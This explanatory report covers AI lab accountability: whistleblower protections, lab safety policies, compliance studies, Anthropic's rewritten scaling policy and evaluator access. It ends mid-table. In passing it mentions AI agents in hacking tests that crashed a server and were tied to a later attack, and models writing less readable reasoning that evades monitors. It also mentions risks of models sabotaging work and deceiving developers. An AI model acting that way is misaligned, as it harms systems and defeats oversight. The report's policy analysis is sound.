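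The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. They also feared that former colleagues would keep quiet. Korbak says people at OpenAI have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the matter, but frightened employees would be unlikely to say so under their own names. Some staff still talked to Axios that November, but only anonymously.

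### Aschenbrenner and the old exit agreements

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, and reporters could not establish what information was involved (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which Jan Leike co-led. He later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). He also says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took concerns about its security to the board.

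His case closely resembles Balesni's. Each man had taken a worry to the company's leaders, each sent outside researchers a document he considered free of secrets, and OpenAI treated each as a risk to its information. OpenAI's explanations differed, however. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action he was fired for, which made it look worse, and Mowshowitz suspects that this experience may have influenced how little OpenAI said in 2026. Most of the outsiders Mowshowitz quotes believed the researchers because of this history. Two similar disputes two years apart are a reason to want an explanation, but they don't establish what happened in the second.

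The threat of dismissal only deters current staff. For departing staff, OpenAI used to have exit agreements with a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Such a clause goes much further than an ordinary duty of confidentiality, because it stops people from calling the lab reckless even if they reveal nothing confidential.

OpenAI's paperwork also allowed it to cancel equity that an employee had already earned. For a researcher with several years at a fast-growing company, that could be most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April 2024 and said he gave up equity to be free to criticise OpenAI (Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). The public heard from him because he was willing to give it up, but could not count the people who kept their equity and stayed silent. This is another form of the selection bias that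 affects leaked warnings.

The agreements came to light that spring, and OpenAI dropped the terms. A spokesperson said it had removed them from its departure process, though a group of senators still asked it to promise not to enforce existing agreements (Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). Altman confirmed that both the nondisparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity had been removed (news report republished by CapEdge). Anthropic renounced nondisparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. This is one of the few cases in which publicity clearly changed how labs treat their staff, probably because the terms were in writing and their meaning was beyond dispute.

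### What the labs' policies promise

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes the most detailed comparison of labs' current whistleblowing rules. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, it chose nine companies, mostly by how capable their models were, and gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing.

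Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then gave the companies letter grades. Each reviewer covered the areas they knew best and decided how much weight each indicator deserved, and the institute averaged the results. Three of the four indicators in the governance and accountability area concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. In this area Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The other five companies got a D- or an F.

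The institute's own staff scored the quality of the policies separately, on 29 items worth up to 10 points each. They took most of the items from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. The table gives the results for five of the companies.

| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
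| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| How the company investigates | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the reporting system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The institute gave no points wherever it found no information, so a company that scored zero could still have a policy that it keeps secret.

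The top three companies have close overall scores, but these are based on quite different evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies. Google has a public code of conduct but no public whistleblowing policy, and it earned much of its score through its survey answers. For instance, it got 10 out of 10 for protecting employees who go to the media as a last resort, compared with 5 for OpenAI and 0 for Anthropic. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true, so a Google employee would be unwise to rely on that answer when deciding whether to talk to a journalist.

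Only five of the nine companies returned the survey, and one of those, Z.ai, skipped the questions on whistleblowing. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not reply, so its score is based on its submission for the previous edition. Meta answered that it was developing a new procedure for AI risks that would allow anonymous reports. All of those reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee who objects to a decision by the Chief AI Officer would need another route. Meta and Anthropic both scored zero on whether they have a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

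OpenAI's weakest results are directly relevant to the October dispute. The company scored zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, and 2 for protecting reports that it had deceived evaluators, regulators or the public. Anthropic and Google got full marks on both. The institute published the scores in July, before the leak inquiry began, so the dispute cannot have influenced them. OpenAI got full marks for its list of prohibited forms of retaliation. Such a ban helps when everyone agrees why a manager dismissed someone, but it can't settle an argument about the manager's motives.

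No company earned any points on the items that would show how a policy works in practice, which are checking on whistleblowers for a year after an investigation, measuring whether the system works, and having an outsider certify it. The reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it in practice by actively enforcing a nondisparagement agreement.

An anonymous survey can show whether employees trust these arrangements. The institute's standard for good practice includes one in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a result, given with the number of respondents, would be more informative about a lab than its policy score. The available numbers come from petitions instead. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and Wang guessed that its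 total of nearly 1,400 names was 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs. People who sign a public letter have already decided that it is safe to do so, so these figures are weak evidence of whether other employees feel safe speaking up.

### What the law protects

An employee who doesn't trust the company's policy can turn to the law. The most specific protection is in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and otherwise deals with transparency about frontier models. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees for reporting dangers, but it covers only certain employees, certain dangers and reports made to certain people.

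SB 53's special protections apply to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would normally qualify, but an engineer who notices something alarming while fixing the training software might not. Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, but that law protects reports of illegal conduct. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the result as tiered. The new rules don't protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This is a significant gap because labs use contractors for a good deal of testing.

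An employee who raises a concern needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the frontier AI part of the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk", in the wording FindLaw reproduces.

The law defines that risk narrowly. It must be foreseeable that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*). The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

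The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack of roughly that kind, but the known damage was nowhere near that size. Even an employee who had predicted it exactly would have had to argue that weak monitoring could lead to something much worse. That argument is reasonable, but a person deciding whether to risk their job would rather not depend on it. It is often easier to report a violation. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports that one of them has broken its own framework is reporting a breach of the law.

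The California statute protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It also bars contracts and policies that would prevent such reports, and it requires companies to tell staff about these rights, for example by posting notices at work and informing new hires (Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025)).

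The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel as well. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses (Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). If OpenAI executives had received the emails about monitoring through this channel, and the emails had met the legal threshold, the company would have had to give the senders monthly updates, not just a remark about the release schedule.

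SB 53 could also force a company to explain a disputed dismissal. An employee who sues must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI could not meet that standard with a general reference to a breach of trust. But the three researchers would have to identify a protected report. Balesni's messages to Greenblatt would not qualify, but his talks with a board member and a senior executive about readable reasoning might, if a court accepted that the danger was specific and catastrophic enough.

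The EU's rules cover more people. Its 2019 whistleblowing directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff, job applicants and those who help someone make a report. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the Act. Whistleblowers can report to the company or directly to a public authority, and the European AI Office has set up its own channel for reports. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

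The concern must still involve a breach of EU law, but the directive defines a breach broadly enough to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a lab that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the Act. The main weakness is that the largest labs do most of their training and testing in the United States, where employees could not count on a European law to protect their jobs.

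In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. The recipients of protected reports would include regulators, the attorney general, members of Congress and managers. Employees could not sign these rights away.

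### Telling an evaluator about a lawful danger

Suppose an engineer at a lab in California notices that each new version of a model writes down less of its reasoning. The lab's monitors catch less as a result. The lab made no promise about readable reasoning in its safety framework, so it is breaking neither the law nor its own rules. The engineer raises the concern with a manager, who decides to carry on. The engineer then describes the problem to an outside evaluator who is working on the lab's models, and the lab dismisses the engineer for disclosing confidential information.

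| Rule | Is the person covered? | Does the concern count? | Does telling an evaluator count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Yes | No, it requires illegal conduct | No |
| SB 53 | Only if risk is part of the job | Only if the danger is specific and catastrophic | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, for work in the EU | Perhaps, if the lab neglects systemic risk | Normally no |
| Proposed federal act | Yes | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |

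The engineer would probably lose under all four laws. The main obstacle is the last column, and a broader definition of danger would not remove it. Legislators wrote these laws for people who report to an authority or to their employer, and an evaluator is neither. Telling the manager first may have been protected, but that protection does not cover the later conversation with someone else.

One reason to draw the line there is that an attorney general has legal duties and the power to investigate, while anyone can call themselves an evaluator. A law that protected disclosures to any safety researcher would let a competitor or a foreign government easily obtain trade secrets through a researcher sympathetic to them. But the rule also discourages the engineer from going to the people best able to judge the evidence. A state lawyer is unlikely to know whether a change in a model's reasoning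 matters, but an evaluator who already has access to the model might find out within days.

A lab could remove the problem by giving staff permission to talk to its evaluator. The EU directive allows a company to have an outside party run its internal reporting channel, and nothing prevents a lab from naming its evaluator as one of the people to whom employees may report. Anthropic took a step towards this in the autumn of 2026, when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its own employees that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories. One exception is model architecture, which Anthropic thinks is especially likely to leak. A worry about unreadable reasoning may be hard to explain without discussing architecture, so the engineer in the example might still be unable to explain it fully.

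OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are more restrictive. The company can choose which employees some of its evaluators talk to (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, may discuss confidential matters only with approved staff and must keep records of formal conversations (Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026)).

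*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms keep office gossip from being published as fact and allow a real warning to influence what Apollo examines, but they don't protect the employee who gave the warning.

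Korbak and colleagues had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November terms partly do this for approved employees. OpenAI says that evaluators can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. But if one of those people approaches Apollo first, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The engineer in the example therefore could not warn Apollo without OpenAI hearing about it.

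## Studies of whether labs keep their voluntary commitments

Outsiders who cannot talk to a lab's staff can still compare what the lab promised with what it has published. In a compliance study, researchers do this systematically: they split a promise into items small enough to check, search for public evidence on each one, and give the company a score.

The White House commitments of 2023 were an obvious candidate for study. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made them that July, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and use AI on major social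 problems. The White House created no way to monitor what the companies did afterward.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these eight commitments into 30 items, using the commitments' own words, and scored 16 companies one or zero on each. One item, for example, covered the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a product. A company scored one if it named such a team and published evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

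Two of the researchers scored every item independently and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and settled the others by discussing them with their co-authors. Two people who awarded half the points at random would still agree about half the time, so 75.6% is less agreement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

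The study used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and news reports. A score of zero therefore means the study found no adequate public evidence. A lab with excellent but secret security gets the same zero as a lab with no security. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could score badly and still have kept its word.

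The method can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. A lab that describes a good policy and then ignores it would also score well. Its score would not drop even if a newspaper printed employees' emails complaining about this.

### What the White House scores show

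The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The table shows how much the results varied between items.

| Item | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses the model is not suitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
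| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Have a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on commitments they would probably have kept anyway. Every company tells customers what its model can do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this. The commitments companies did worst on include several that matter most during training and testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. OpenAI was one of 14 companies that did not show they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

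Protection of model weights averaged 17%, the lowest score of any commitment. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that does not fit its own results, in which 11 companies scored zero, three scored two-thirds and none scored higher.) Companies have a good reason to say little about security, because details could help an attacker. But at least one company got the point on each security item, so the others could probably have revealed more without much risk.

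Some high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for having a forum for sharing information because they had joined the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, got the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Some of them earned a point for being members, but that explains little of the gap. The forum also publishes guidance on keeping commitments like these. A simpler explanation is that its members are large AI developers that publish a lot about their models, while several of the other companies, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly build products for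 businesses.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no comparable scores from before July 2023. The companies that signed that month averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were a better fit for the commitments.

Even if a company scored perfectly, we would learn little about a training run, because the safety commitments dealt mainly with tests before public release and applied only to models more powerful than existing ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what evidence would count as keeping them, and that each company publish a report within about six months on what it has done.

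### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do this.

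Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, months before the summit. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks by March 2026, so at least four signatories still had none more than a year after the deadline. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and did not finish its framework until that August.

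A company could meet the deadline with a weak framework, because the Seoul commitments let each company set its own limits. Checking whether a lab follows its framework is harder, and much of the evidence comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic's public history of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists lapses the company found in a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area Anthropic did not design its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required.

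Anthropic considered the risk minimal in each case. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between them from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse, and it changed the policy on safety margins because it did not know how to measure them with confidence. These changes may have been sensible, but they also show why a lab that writes its own rules can't really fail its own review, since it can rewrite any rule it finds hard to meet.

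The policy also promises an outside review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI has been slower to update its framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although it had promised to review the document at least once a year. OpenAI could have reviewed it and found nothing to change, but the text still describes a corporate structure that no longer exists.

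A more serious problem is that the framework did not specify safeguards for models that reach the "Critical" level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model got that far. In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking without having added them. It had paused some work on Astra as the model approached the threshold, so the framework did influence its decisions. But OpenAI was choosing the safeguards when it already had the model, which a framework is supposed to prevent.

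Besides its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties in California if it breaks this second framework, which Not For Private Gain calls watered-down. The second framework omits the Preparedness Framework's halt to further development when a model reaches the Critical level. Where the Preparedness Framework provides for tests by outside parties, the second says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

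Lawyers have good reason to draft cautiously when a mistake can lead to a fine, and OpenAI has not withdrawn the more demanding framework. But the difference is informative, because a company that was sure it would stop at the Critical level would lose little by saying so in the document a regulator can enforce.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop work on a dangerous model, and withdrew it in February 2026. In 2023, it told a British government summit that under its policy, if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful models until safeguards were ready. When Anthropic launched the policy, it said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" whenever its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* refers more directly to "our commitment to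 pause the scaling".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before 3.0, sorted safeguards into levels. One level, ASL-3, was meant to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing from stealing or misusing a model. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company didn't yet have. If it had already trained such a model and couldn't protect it even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these promises with recommendations for the whole industry and a shorter list of things Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do.

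| Situation | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | On the industry recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| A rival is less careful | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | No separate rule | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", until it loses its lead |
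| All close rivals are careful | No separate rule | Delay until Anthropic's safety is at least as good as theirs |

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. The 2023 policy allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 revision extended it to any competitor about to cross a threshold without such protection.

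The 2026 rewrite mainly changed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals did not match them. It now begins with the safeguards it already has, and promises stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them or if it is well ahead. The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

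Anthropic has not promised to delay in the most likely kind of race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Even when a promise does apply, Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals are careful enough.

OpenAI has a similar exception. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The two exceptions could reinforce each other. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because of a third company, Anthropic could cite OpenAI as a reason not to strengthen its own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has also found that labs weakened their pledges.

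Anthropic kept its existing protections and added some new duties. It publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that also covers internal models that pose significant extra risk. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, but these only required it to launch some ambitious security projects and write an internal report on how it stores data. An update that month clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should. When it delayed its next pretraining run that autumn, it was therefore using its own discretion, and going ahead would not have broken the policy.

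### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* identifies him as Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that it had not yet faced this situation.

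*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the most detailed defence. Holden Karnofsky helped to invent this kind of policy in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He says the policies were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, because missing a standard they had set for themselves would be embarrassing.

Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy worked, at least in part. He credits it with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons than they would otherwise have been. This required work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He is less sure that the gain justified all the effort, or that the security measures the policy encouraged were the most useful ones.

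The next level would have been far harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within about two years its models would be dangerous enough to need protection from government hackers. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to provide that protection in time without a pause that might last for years. He also thinks the prospect of such demanding requirements distorted the company's risk assessments. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would require it to do something very burdensome.

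Karnofsky argues that a lab could spend years unable to show that the risk from its models is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from its newest model was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a lab stopped work in this position, it could not prove to governments or rivals that they should stop too, and he thinks many of them would conclude that it was raising a false alarm.

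These are good reasons not to promise an open-ended pause, but weaker reasons to drop less demanding promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum budget for its safety goals, or to getting its board's approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level. Neither commitment would have lost it much ground to a rival. They also point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation than it has.

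Competition does not fully explain another change. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an argument that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model was below this threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to confirm. Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold, which freed Anthropic from the duty just as it was about to matter. Anthropic probably didn't rewrite the policy to escape this one duty, since Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite for about a year. It had also kept a related promise, made with an earlier model, to publish a report on the risk that its newest model would sabotage the company's work.

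The autumn 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that labs will accept a short delay without waiting for the others, but they are weak evidence about whether labs would accept a pause of a year or more. Rivals sometimes follow a good example. When Anthropic pledged that year to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI said it would do the same. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a year, so a rival might match that pledge and still use another lab's long pause to get ahead.

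Critics also object to how Anthropic let people interpret its old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic can answer that it never claimed the policy was permanent, since the first version described a framework that would evolve over time (Anthropic, 2023). But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other labs did not, and says the company was responsible for that.

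Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer that it state honestly what it will do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still see a loss, because a company that deployed a model in breach of its own pause rule would have faced intense public scrutiny. They do not expect the same reaction when a company admits in a risk report that the danger is unacceptably high and then justifies going ahead. They also worry that other labs will cite Anthropic as a reason to weaken their own promises without adopting its risk reports.

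### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government still relied on voluntary arrangements in 2026, and made one of them harder to check than the 2023 commitments. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced AI systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, complained that the process was confidential and asked President Trump to publish the framework. Researchers can't study compliance, even roughly, without knowing what the companies agreed to do.

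Trump then signed a public accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

With internal controls, the company checks itself, as it already does under its safety framework. The external auditor is a real advance on the 2023 commitments, which had no such check, but it will achieve little if each company can set its own standard. The board committee's members already have a legal duty to the company, so the committee can question management but is not an outside check.

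Trump also said that he would name someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation and perhaps its good relations with the White House.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has a committee that can delay its models because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it. In October 2025 the company changed from a business controlled by a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It needed both attorneys general to allow the change, and they obtained 20 concessions, which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with California and a parallel statement from Delaware.

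These commitments are much closer to binding than a pledge at a summit, though they are not laws. OpenAI had to write some of them into its corporate charter and others into contracts. It made them to officials who supervise charities and have the power to investigate, and California's official can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI also has to give notice before it changes its mission or who controls it, so it cannot rewrite the main terms without warning, the way it could rewrite its safety framework.

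The most important concession here is that directors making safety and security decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and can require safeguards or halt a release.

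In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the concessions. Its members had opposed the restructuring, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence that it had complied.

| Rating | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
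| Uncertain | 1 | The company has rules on conflicts of interest and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions |
| Too early to say | 2 | A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board |

Not For Private Gain treated missing evidence in the opposite way to Wang and colleagues. When it found no public sign that OpenAI had broken a promise, it usually presumed that OpenAI had kept it. By that standard, OpenAI is keeping 13 of the 20 promises, or 65%. If the reviewers had required public proof for every promise, only the five rated compliant would have counted, and OpenAI would have scored 25%. Readers therefore need to know how researchers treated missing evidence before they can interpret a compliance score.

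The best evidence that a lab kept a commitment is the testimony Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. His testimony is stronger evidence than a company blog post, but he did not say which models the committee delayed or why.

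The Hugging Face incident is the main reason to doubt that OpenAI has kept its rule that directors consider only the mission. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later, shortly before the main attack. This does not prove that anyone put profit first, since engineers can misjudge a danger for many reasons. To show a breach, a reviewer would need to know why the people in charge made these decisions, and the agreements do not require OpenAI to publish their reasons.

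The committee may also lack the means to supervise such decisions. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that anyone on the nonprofit's staff oversees the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that ensures safety.

Kolter was also the one director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint another, and had not done so when the review appeared. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The company's first annual report on its mission was due at about the same time. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report how the committee had used its powers and what the committee had known about the earlier security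 failures. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines those powers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have stopped the June tests even if someone had told it about them.

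## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see, do and publish

A compliance study can use only what a lab makes public. An outside evaluator can ask for more, but the lab decides how much the evaluator sees, for how long, and what they may publish. Because these terms vary, an "independent evaluation" can mean a few days of access to a finished model or several months of questions about how the company trained it.

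### SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, where the main worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, and then got only "4 business days (6 calendar days)," according to its own disclosure, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

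The public knows this because SecureBio reports under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily, and they answer questions about the conditions they worked under and any conflicts of interest. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and SecureBio had a fifth of that time.

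AEF-1 doesn't bind the lab, and SecureBio could publish its results despite falling far short of the 20 days. But readers can see the shortfall and discount the results accordingly. They usually can't do this with a system card, which may give an evaluator's results with very little about how the evaluator reached them.

Short tests are normal. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected earlier examples from system cards and evaluators' reports. The table compares some of them with the Astra test.

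| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
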